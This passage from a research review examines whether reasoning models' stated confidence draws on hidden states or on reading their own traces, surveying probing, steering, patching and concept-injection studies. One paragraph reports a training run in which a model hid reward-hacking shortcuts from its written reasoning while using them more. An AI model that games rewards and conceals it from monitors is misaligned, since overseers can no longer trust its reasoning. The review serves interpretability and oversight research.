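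*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. At the end of the question, before the options, Gemma 3 27B's hidden states contained almost no information about the confidence it later stated. After the options, just before the model answered, the hidden states explained 39% of the variance in that confidence. Gemma seems to need candidate answers before it can form much of its confidence.

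### A reasoning model: Magistral Small

None of these experiments involved a long reasoning trace, so the DeepMind team repeated some of them with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral with 40 layers. Magistral wrote up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and an answer to each TriviaQA question. The team then pasted both into a new prompt and asked Magistral to grade its confidence in the answer. It chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few lower-confidence answers to study.

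Patching and swapping gave much the same results as in Gemma. After the question, trace and answer were damaged, restoring the post-answer state recovered a substantial part of the confidence, but restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Swaps mainly raised confidence in doubtful answers, perhaps because confidence in most of the others was already near the top of the scale.

Noising, which replaces the post-answer state with an average, partly disrupted the rating in Gemma, but in Magistral it had no more effect than the same change at the next token. So although inserting a different post-answer state can shift Magistral's confidence, that state doesn't seem necessary for producing the rating.

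The team's explanation is that the trace holds copies of the same information, so if one copy is missing, the final token can use another. Probes at ten points along the trace recovered more and more information about the eventual rating. They recovered the most at the trace's last token, about as much as at the post-answer token.

This is plausible, and changing a single token is a weak test when a model has a long trace. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which studies reasoning in general, patches every token in the trace because a change at one position may miss the role of a whole passage. A direct test of the explanation for Magistral would be to add noise to the post-answer token and the end of the trace together. If the rating still didn't change, the model would have to be getting its confidence from somewhere else.

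The results for Magistral also don't include the attention-blocking test that provided evidence against just-in-time computation in Gemma. Magistral might therefore compute its confidence only when asked for a rating, by attending to the trace from the final token, which would be self-reading in the most literal sense.

Information about the rating grows along the trace, which fits both explanations. A person guessing the rating after each tenth of the trace would also improve, because they would have read more of the argument and eventually its conclusion. But the same growth would appear if the model's internal estimate improved with each step and the text showed only part of that improvement.

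### How answer tokens read the trace

For a model to base its stated confidence on reading its own chain of thought, later tokens must be able to draw on that text in some detail. Attention studies suggest that they can, although these studies examine how a model writes its answer rather than how it rates its confidence in that answer.

Each layer of a network has many attention heads, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier one. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured their attention in three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. As the models wrote out their answers, the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved forward through the reasoning trace, often ending near "wait" or "alternatively". Sometimes it followed several parallel paths, apparently one for each attempt at a solution. The marker that closes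 the reasoning received very little attention, so it doesn't seem to hold a summary of the trace in the way that the line break after Gemma's answer holds the model's confidence.

One of these heads also helped locate a mistake. The smallest model lost the constant −24 while simplifying an expression because it wrote "C is 0" in its trace without giving a reason. At that point, the head was attending to an earlier remark that a different term, $0r^3$, was zero and could be ignored. An outside reader could notice that the step was unsupported but would have to guess where it came from.

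A model may attend to a token without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also patched hidden states. They used pairs of simple questions, such as "Does a pentagon have 5 or 6 sides?" and "Does a hexagon have 5 or 6 sides?" Copying the hidden state of the decisive token from one trace into the other moved the model up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The effect shifted from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, which is roughly where the heads that follow the trace are. The words in a trace therefore affect the answer through their hidden states, at least in simple questions like these.

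Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, compared attention in correct and wrong solutions to school maths problems. In correct solutions, attention usually moved steadily forward through the trace and kept returning to key steps, such as the problem's constraints and the conclusion, while in wrong solutions it was usually diffuse. Three annotators looked for the orderly pattern in 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, and found it in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. As a yes-or-no confidence signal, the pattern would have an AUROC of 0.94, though the annotators may have been biased if they could see which solutions were correct.

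A disorderly pattern seems like a cue that a model could use and a reader of the text would lack, though it may just reflect a disorderly trace. In one example, the trace reached the correct result but was long, cluttered and full of "wait", and the model then gave a wrong answer. A reader could have seen both the clutter and that the answer didn't match the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues interpret orderly reading as a sign of internal certainty. Steering the model towards orderly reading raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.1% and the average probability of the most likely token from 82.8% to 84.1%. The increase in probability only weakly supports their interpretation, because Welch and colleagues found that such probabilities can rise when a trace settles on an answer, even a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask the model to state its confidence, so we don't know whether its stated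 confidence would reflect how its answer tokens read the trace.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

If an internal state drives a model's stated confidence, Kumaran's June 2026 study suggests that this state mainly represents whether the model will stand by its answer. In the study, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

This gap also appears in models without reasoning, with a median of 0.13 in AUROC across four of them, compared with 0.16 for the reasoning models. It doesn't seem to depend on the instructions either. The original instructions warned the models that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its answers to one set of questions instead of 72%, but the gap remained. The decisions to withhold answers were still somewhat related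 to correctness, since all the reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than correct ones on every benchmark, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

The models without reasoning also allow a better test of whether the gap comes only from applying a cut-off to an honest estimate, because their token probabilities better measure the evidence for an answer. When Kumaran removed what stated confidence shares with these probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were an honest estimate plus noise, and the probabilities captured most of the evidence, the remainder should predict neither.

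#### Probing the decision in advance

Kumaran then looked for the decision whether to withhold an answer inside Gemma 4 31B, which answered without reasoning. Probes on the model's state after it answered predicted whether it would later withhold the answer (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (0.66). The model had not yet seen that it could withhold anything. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared later. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results.

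Much of this difference is expected. Gemma always chose its most probable token, so its weights and the text completely determined the decision, and a good enough probe could predict it perfectly. Correctness also depends on facts outside the network. If a network has learned that the Danish Order of the Elephant is Swedish, its hidden states may contain no sign of the mistake.

Kumaran adds that the directions the two probes found were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01, as if the network represented the decision and correctness separately. But the correctness probe was weak, so its direction was probably noisy. In a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, noisy estimates of two directions tend to be nearly perpendicular even if the true directions overlap.

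#### Steering the decision

The steering results are more informative. Kumaran computed a direction from answers with high and low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with a direction for token probability, and added the rest at the point where Gemma 4 decides whether to answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, probably because the model withheld only 15% of its answers without steering. A direction computed from stated confidence can therefore change whether the model gives its answer. Since Gemma 4 produced no trace, this link between stated confidence and withholding can't come from reading the same trace twice. That explanation remains possible for the reasoning models.

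Steering had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where it changed Gemma 3 27B's share of withheld answers from 66.5% to 7.0%. However, they built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over withholding with cases where it only slightly preferred answering. The direction therefore partly measured the tendency to withhold, so it isn't surprising that steering along it changed how often the model withheld answers. The June study avoids this problem because its direction came from a task in which the model couldn't withhold its answer.

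The earlier work also tested whether Gemma 3 had extra knowledge of its own correctness. The hidden state just before the model's answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After Kumaran and colleagues controlled for stated confidence and token probability, any remaining information about correctness in that state didn't help predict which answers the model would withhold (0.51). They conclude that internal confidence, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is correct, drives the decision to withhold an answer.

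### An internal state computed from text

The interventions leave little doubt that Gemma 3 27B has an internal confidence state that affects the confidence it reports. They do not show whether this state contains information that an outside reader lacks, because the model computes it from its weights and the visible text.

The prompt for Gemma's confidence rating was worded differently from the prompt it had first answered, so the hidden states also differed. The ratings Gemma gave with its original answers explained only 40% of the variance in the later ratings. The model could no longer use anything that existed only in the original run, yet it still formed a confidence state that drove its rating. In this respect, Gemma was in the same position as another model that receives the question and answer as text.

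Another model reading the same answer might well form a similar state at the same line break, based on its own knowledge of Danish orders. The experiments didn't test this, because Gemma and Magistral rated only their own answers. If Gemma formed the same kind of state after another model's answer, the state would be part of a general ability to judge answers and wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge in particular.

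Gemma's state could still give Gemma an advantage, because the state may reflect how well Gemma itself learned the fact. To test this, researchers would have to predict Gemma's correctness from its own post-answer states and from those of an equally capable model. *Masked by Consensus* made such a comparison with hidden states at the end of the question and found only a small advantage, on factual questions where the models disagreed. The DeepMind experiments did not make this comparison with post-answer states.

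Cached retrieval is also compatible with self-reading. A model that infers its confidence from its trace could assess each sentence as it writes it and carry the result forward in its hidden states, instead of rereading the trace when asked for its confidence. By the end of the trace, it would have a confidence state that a researcher could find with a probe, change with steering and transplant into another run, even if that state came entirely from the wording of the trace.

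In the Danish example, the state at the end of the trace might combine doubts the model wrote down with doubts it didn't. Steering, patching and swapping change the whole state at once, so they can't separate the two kinds of doubt. A probe can help only if it predicts correctness better than a classifier given only the text.

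## How much internal uncertainty reaches the written reasoning

The self-reading and internal-access explanations predict different confidence only when a model's hidden states and its trace disagree. For example, a model's hidden states might strongly favor Denmark as the origin of the Order of the Elephant, while its trace includes "Wait, maybe it's from another country" because the model often produces such phrases. The trace might also express no doubt when the answer is a guess. If such mismatches are rare, it hardly matters in practice which explanation is right. Where they occur, researchers can check whether the stated confidence follows the hidden states or the text.

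### Settled answers and deliberating traces

*Reasoning Theater* looked for cases where a model keeps deliberating in its written reasoning after it has settled on an answer. It tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions from two sources. These were a corrected version of the MMLU exam, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions.

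The researchers cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut. They did this by applying a probe to the hidden states, forcing the model to choose an option immediately, and having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text. Gemini had to name the answer the model had committed to in the text, or reply "N/A" if it hadn't committed to one yet. Probes that used the hidden state of a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that combines information from many tokens.

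On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The table shows how much Gemini's rate of improvement differed from that of the other two methods. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model worked it out.

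| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe came to assign a high probability to an answer that was correct only for Python 2. When R1 wrote in its trace that the question was about Python 3, the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

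The gap on easy questions doesn't show that R1 had information an outside reader lacked. The traces were mostly missing the answers, which other capable models also know. Gemini's instructions allowed it to reply "N/A" so that it wouldn't work out the answer itself. A reader without that option could have answered many of the MMLU questions from its own knowledge.

The probes were also well calibrated. On MMLU, R1 would have kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens if it had stopped reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence. R1's hidden states therefore contained a usable confidence estimate early in many traces. But the researchers didn't ask R1 how confident it was, so we don't know whether it could have stated that estimate.

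The result also may not apply to smaller models. In the versions of R1 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the one in the Danish example, the probe's accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. Smaller models seem to need the trace to reach an answer, so there is less of a gap between their internal answer and their written reasoning.

#### Whether the hesitation is genuine

If R1's deliberation is often performative, its hesitations might be too. *Reasoning Theater* checked this on 522 MMLU traces. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Gemini marked every step that contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 confident traces and 4.5% in the others.

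The abstract describes these hesitations as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in internal belief, which is too strong. If the traces in both groups were equally long, about a quarter of the hesitations would come from traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. If every trace had 30 steps and hesitations occurred independently, about 45% of the high-confidence traces would contain at least one, compared with 75% of the others. Checking only whether a trace contained any hesitation would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.65. The hesitations carry information about internal uncertainty, but a reader who relied on them would miss much of that uncertainty.

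It is also unclear whether hesitation follows a change in the hidden states or causes it. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. This pattern didn't appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the hesitations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially depending on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count.

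### What hidden states add to the visible text

A probe can be accurate even if it uses only information that is also available in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, therefore compared probes with text-only classifiers. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. At the end of the reasoning trace, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence count, sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

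The difference is statistically reliable, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. But the difference is smaller than the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues set in advance for counting a probe as using information in the hidden states. The text classifier also didn't understand the mathematics, so a reader who did might predict as well as the probe.

The probe was worst at spotting failures caused by a single decisive error. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the reasoning from many points in each wrong trace and counted how often the model still reached the correct answer. In some traces, the model could have succeeded until one step ruined the attempt, while in others it could still have recovered at every point they tested. For the larger model, the probe gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct to 81% of the wrong answers in the ruined traces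 and 47% of those in the recoverable ones. After a decisive error, the probe often rated the hidden states as highly as those behind a correct answer. A stated confidence based on those states would be too high, much like that of a reader who had missed the error.

However, another probe on the same hidden states gave the opposite ranking. Subhnil and colleagues trained it on how often the restarted attempts succeeded, and also changed several other parts of the training. The original probe scored a ruined trace higher than a recoverable one in 76% of comparisons, and the new probe did so in 40%. Hidden states evidently don't contain a single confidence figure that every probe will find, so a model's reported "internal confidence" depends partly on how the researchers trained the probe.

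#### Looped language models

A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one, and each pass starts from the hidden states that the previous pass produced. It therefore does more hidden computation for each word it writes than an ordinary transformer, which passes each token through its layers once. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines the Ouro family of looped models, mostly in a 2.6-billion-parameter version that runs its 48 layers four times. The technique may also be spreading to large commercial models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use something similar, called "recurrent depth".

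Looping gives a model more opportunity to form an estimate that doesn't appear in its text. When Kirin used probes to pick the best of several finished answers, a probe at the eighth layer succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing, although the text was the same on each pass. Anyone with the weights can still recompute all these hidden states from the text, as with an ordinary transformer. Probes of the same kind also worked on an ordinary transformer, so reading this information doesn't require looping.

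Kirin then tested whether a probe of Ouro's hidden states could predict success on synthetic logic puzzles before the trace stated an answer. Using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. This gap may overstate the amount of hidden information, because some puzzles were harder than others and the token probabilities didn't capture that.

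On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin therefore added simple facts about each puzzle to the comparison, such as its length and the number of proof steps. With these facts, the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 that the hidden states reached alone. Adding the hidden states to the token probabilities and puzzle facts raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for this improvement of 0.053 ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing across puzzles.

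Difficulty can't explain a difference between two attempts at the same puzzle, though. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, each containing one correct and one wrong attempt. The token probabilities and puzzle facts did so in 52%. So something in the first 48 tokens, or in the hidden states behind them, distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones, which a confidence figure based only on the question could not do.

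Most of this difference was also in the text. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 75% of the pairs, and a small language model trained to read them did so in 72%. The probe beat the same small language model by about 10 percentage points on an earlier set of puzzles, but it was unclear whether it did better on the pairs that Kirin had held back for testing.

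Kirin found a likely reason for the agreement. Both the probe and the text classifiers seem to have picked up early signs that the model was rushing. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer sooner than the correct one. The probe did well on these pairs (76%) but no better than chance on the rest (52%). On school maths problems and in a related version of the model, the probe's advantage over chance in comparing attempts at the same question was too small to be reliable.

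Kirin didn't ask Ouro for its confidence, and found no evidence that Ouro uses what the probe detects. For example, steering Ouro's hidden states along directions taken from probes didn't improve its answers. Similar steering did change Gemma's stated confidence in the DeepMind experiments, so a model may use such a signal to rate an answer but not to write one.

### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

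Probes for correctness don't show how well the wording of a trace expresses the model's own uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two step by step. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, after the researchers had checked that its ratings agreed well with people's. They then estimated the internal confidence of the same step in three ways:

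- The token measure is high when the model strongly prefers one next token to the alternatives and low when several are about equally likely.
- The hidden-state measure also starts from token probabilities, but uses hidden states to weight them and carries confidence over from earlier steps.
- The resampling measure has the model write the step again ten times from the same starting point, and takes the share of versions that are consistent with the original.

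The decisiveness of a step had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the token measure, 0.210 with the hidden-state measure and 0.163 with the resampling measure. Some internal uncertainty therefore reaches the wording, but how much depends heavily on the measure.

The measures disagree because they measure different things. Devic and colleagues found that words such as "maybe" and "wait" often appear where many continuations are likely. The token measure therefore partly detects the hedges themselves. The hidden-state measure changes more slowly, since a doubtful step early in the trace still lowers it later. Resampling tests whether the model would take the same step again. In the Danish example, the model might next check Sweden in one version and Norway in another, and resampling would count this as inconsistency even if the model were equally sure of Denmark both times.

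Gani and colleagues summarise the match between decisiveness $D$ and internal confidence $C$ at a step $s$ as

$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|.$$

The scores, averaged over steps and then over ranges of confidence, were mostly between 0.65 and 0.80 for the two main reasoning models. Such scores can overstate how well the wording tracks internal confidence, so the correlations are the better guide here. For example, if every step sounds 0.7 decisive while internal confidence varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the average score is 0.90, even though the wording gives no information about which steps are doubtful.

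#### Hesitation as a learned style

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions of them trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the averages on SuperGPQA, a hard exam that Yoon and colleagues also used.

| Model | Decisiveness | Hidden-state measure | Token measure | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 800 |
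| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-trained | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-trained | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 8,100 |

Training made both models sound much less sure, but their internal confidence mostly stayed the same or rose. Only Qwen's token measure fell, and by much less than its decisiveness did. The models seem to have copied R1's hesitant style without becoming more uncertain. This would help explain why R1-Distill, which also learned from R1's output, ranked its answers better after Yoon and colleagues removed its hedges. A model that hedges out of habit lowers its confidence in right answers too.

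Averages can't show whether the remaining hedges are informative, because a model that hedges everywhere might still hedge most where it is least sure. Telling the models that they had privileged access to their own confidence barely changed the average match between wording and internal confidence, although Gani and colleagues write that the same kind of instruction had worked for models without reasoning.

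#### Uncertainty about facts in biographies

In a short answer, the trace and the stated confidence concern a single claim, but a biography contains many claims, and the model may be sure of only some. In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) studied biographies written by smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Xu used a language model to label each factual sentence in the traces as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Xu also split the traces and biographies into individual facts and checked these against Wikipedia.

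Models were slightly more likely to include a fact in the finished biography if the trace presented it with high certainty. The certainty of the wording matched the accuracy of the facts to some degree, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls the results preliminary and doesn't report the size of the effect. The results suggest that a finished text can leave out doubts expressed in the trace, since a speculative birthplace reads like any other in the biography.

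### Which one stated confidence follows

Xu also had the models judge whether individual facts from their biographies were true. They could do this when they saw only the fact, but were more easily misled when they saw the full trace. Without the trace, a model had to rely on what its weights contained about the person. With the trace, it was apparently influenced by its earlier reasoning even where that reasoning was wrong. This favours self-reading when the trace and the weights conflict, although a true-or-false judgement isn't a stated confidence.

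Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models, three of them with visible reasoning traces, 200 questions about famous and obscure facts. Each prompt included a document with a wrong answer. The models explained their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then either followed the document or kept to what they had learned in training.

In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. The paired explanations hardly differed in meaning. They scored 0.784 on a measure of semantic similarity, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, accepted the claim that Tsutomu Seki was a politician under one set of instructions and rejected it under the other. Both times it described him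 as an astronomer who had discovered comets and also taught guitar, and rated its confidence at 4.

Among obscure facts, the confidence ratings themselves were slightly higher when the model had answered the question correctly before it saw the document. The correlation was 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Within this group, confidence had no relation to how well known the subject was, so fame alone can't explain the difference.

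The experiment doesn't establish Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that genuine self-knowledge is in the confidence ratings rather than the arguments, because the models stated their confidence after writing the explanation and could have taken it from there. For example, when GPT-4o changed its answer, some of its explanations changed from specific facts to "I do not have specific knowledge", which any reader would notice. A measure of overall similarity can also miss a short hedge in a long passage of identical facts. No outside reader rated the same explanations, so the weak signal in the ratings might also be in the text.

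Explanations written for the user also differ from the trace. For the three models with visible traces, the similarity between opposite decisions was 0.709 in the traces and 0.787 in the explanations. Most of this difference came from Gemini. A person who sees only the explanation may therefore miss doubts that the model wrote in its trace.

### How training changes the link

Some of the best evidence that internal uncertainty shapes the written reasoning comes from an experiment in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. A team at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology had two small models without reasoning training solve each of a set of school maths problems ten times. If a model got a problem right seven times, the team trained it to state 70% after its answer to that problem. The training scored only the confidence figure, so the model was free to write any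 reasoning and any answer.

Training made Llama-3.2-3B, the larger model, much better at judging its answers, raising the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.51 to 0.81. Its reasoning also changed, although nothing in the training rewarded this. The share of answers containing self-checking, such as "let me double-check" or "recalculate", rose from under 1.5% to about 20%, mostly in answers where the model went on to state low confidence. Average answer length grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and the answers with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the average answer before training. This last comparison exaggerates the change, because low confidence tends to go with hard problems, which need longer answers anyway.

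In a control run, the team replaced the confidence labels with random ones. Answers were then about 49 tokens shorter than with the correct labels, which removed roughly four fifths of the increase in length. Most of the increase therefore depended on labels that matched the model's real chances of success, rather than just on having a confidence question after the answer.

The model stated its confidence after its answer, so the stated confidence can't have caused the self-checking. A plausible explanation is that training strengthened an internal estimate of whether the model would succeed. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence, so a stronger estimate could affect both. The model might also have learned to treat a long answer as a sign of low confidence, but this alone wouldn't explain why the answers became longer. The experiment doesn't show how much the stated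 confidence depended directly on the internal estimate and how much on the self-checking that the estimate seems to have triggered.

Training can also weaken this link. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend) also affected the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. Dragan and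 Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the penalty on the reasoning as accidental and cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run concerned shortcuts, and Google's figures don't cover uncertainty. But if training penalised phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure", a model might similarly stop writing them while remaining just as unsure. An outside reader would then be overconfident in the answer, and so would the model if it judged its confidence by reading the trace.

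## Designing an experiment that separates the explanations

Researchers can test whether a model's reports draw on its hidden states by planting a known state in the network and asking the model about it. The text stays the same, so an outside reader could not detect the change. Most of these tests concern planted concepts rather than confidence in an answer, but they show which controls a test of confidence would need.

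### Planting a known state

Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden states after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its hidden states after the same request with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and answered, Lindsey added the pattern to its hidden states at one layer.

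A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the injected word, and then identified the thought correctly. Otherwise the model might have noticed a word like "bread" in its own text and inferred the injection from it. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no".

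Smaller models can fail this last check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" in general, even to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the model's apparent detections.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". At one setting, the altered model also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is.

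*Latent Introspection* found more sensitivity to which concept was injected. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false reports. The model's choice among nine concepts also carried more information about the injected one, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.2 or so. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not the model has recognised it.

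### Noticing only that something is odd

Singh and colleagues object more broadly that, in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the model's accuracy can't show which one it detects. To separate them, they match each internal change with an extra trial in which they tell the model "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt and leave its hidden states unchanged.

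Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result when they could only choose between an injection and no injection, but they also often classified prompt changes as injections. When given a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama still mostly chose the injection and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Their reports therefore aren't specific to interventions on hidden states.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspective access even if it is anomaly detection. They require that the report depend on the change, that the influence be internal, and that the change not simply translate into the answer. In their task, the model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept pattern at one of them or at none. The model must name the position or answer "none", and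 only its first output token counts, so it can't use its own text as evidence.

The three models that Zou and colleagues tested named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour the right position over the others. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama-3.1-8B also named a position in 87% of trials where nothing had changed.

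*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances to its internal states. Some features respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress other features that produce a default "no". This mechanism looks like anomaly detection and involves more than a single direction that promotes "yes". When the researchers removed the direction behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore have internal information that its training discourages it from reporting.

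Whether such a mechanism counts as introspection matters less for the question about confidence. A model that lowered its confidence whenever its hidden states looked unusual would have internal access, but its confidence would also drop for reasons unrelated to the answer. An experiment has to distinguish doubt about Denmark from a general disturbance in the hidden states.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the hidden states of eight open models during ordinary benchmark questions, for instance by scaling them, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007, although probes in two of the models detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of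 0.647. A model's confidence can evidently reflect an internal change that its answer does not. A drop in confidence after an intervention may therefore be only a sign of damage.

### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can change their hidden states, rather than whether they can report them. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to alter their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. The model had to write the same sentence on every turn. A probe then measured a property of the hidden states over that sentence, such as how positive they were. The model saw only the resulting score, from 0 to 100, and was supposed to maximise it. Some sessions rewarded positive states, some rewarded negative ones, and some gave random scores.

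After 50 turns, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the intended direction, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. In the published sentiment example, positivity rose under all three scoring rules, including the random one. Even the significant differences may not reflect control. As positivity rises, scores go up under one rule and down under the other, and a run of good scores could itself make the hidden states more positive.

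Aoki and colleagues accept that failing this task doesn't rule out the ability. Controlling a state is also harder than reporting it, so the result is weak evidence about stated confidence. The design is still useful because it keeps the model's output the same and uses a target that a reader can't infer from the conversation.

### Who judges and what they judge

An experiment on confidence could combine these ideas with the outside-reader comparisons. It would need a reasoning model with open weights, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and questions with short, easily marked answers. Four judges would each see four kinds of material.

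| Judge | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| The model, at the end of its own reasoning | Stated confidence as a user would get it |
| A fresh copy of the model, in a new conversation | The effect of presenting the trace as someone else's text |
| A sibling from the same model family | Knowledge that the two models share from early training |
| An unrelated model of equal skill | What a competent outsider can learn from the text |

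The judges always see the question and the final answer, along with the model's own trace, a paraphrase of it, another model's trace for the same question, or no trace. They state their confidence immediately, because a judge that reasoned first would be solving the question for itself.

The paraphrase has to keep every step and every degree of doubt but change the wording. In the Danish example, "I'm not 100% sure" might become "some doubt remains". If the model judges its own trace better than the unrelated reader does, but loses this advantage with the paraphrase, the advantage may come only from familiarity with its own style.

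#### What the fresh copy controls for

A fresh copy of the model has the same weights, so if the researcher gives it the complete original conversation, it should state the same confidence as the original, apart from random variation from sampling tokens. A larger difference would mean that the set-up has a mistake or that the copy didn't receive some of the text.

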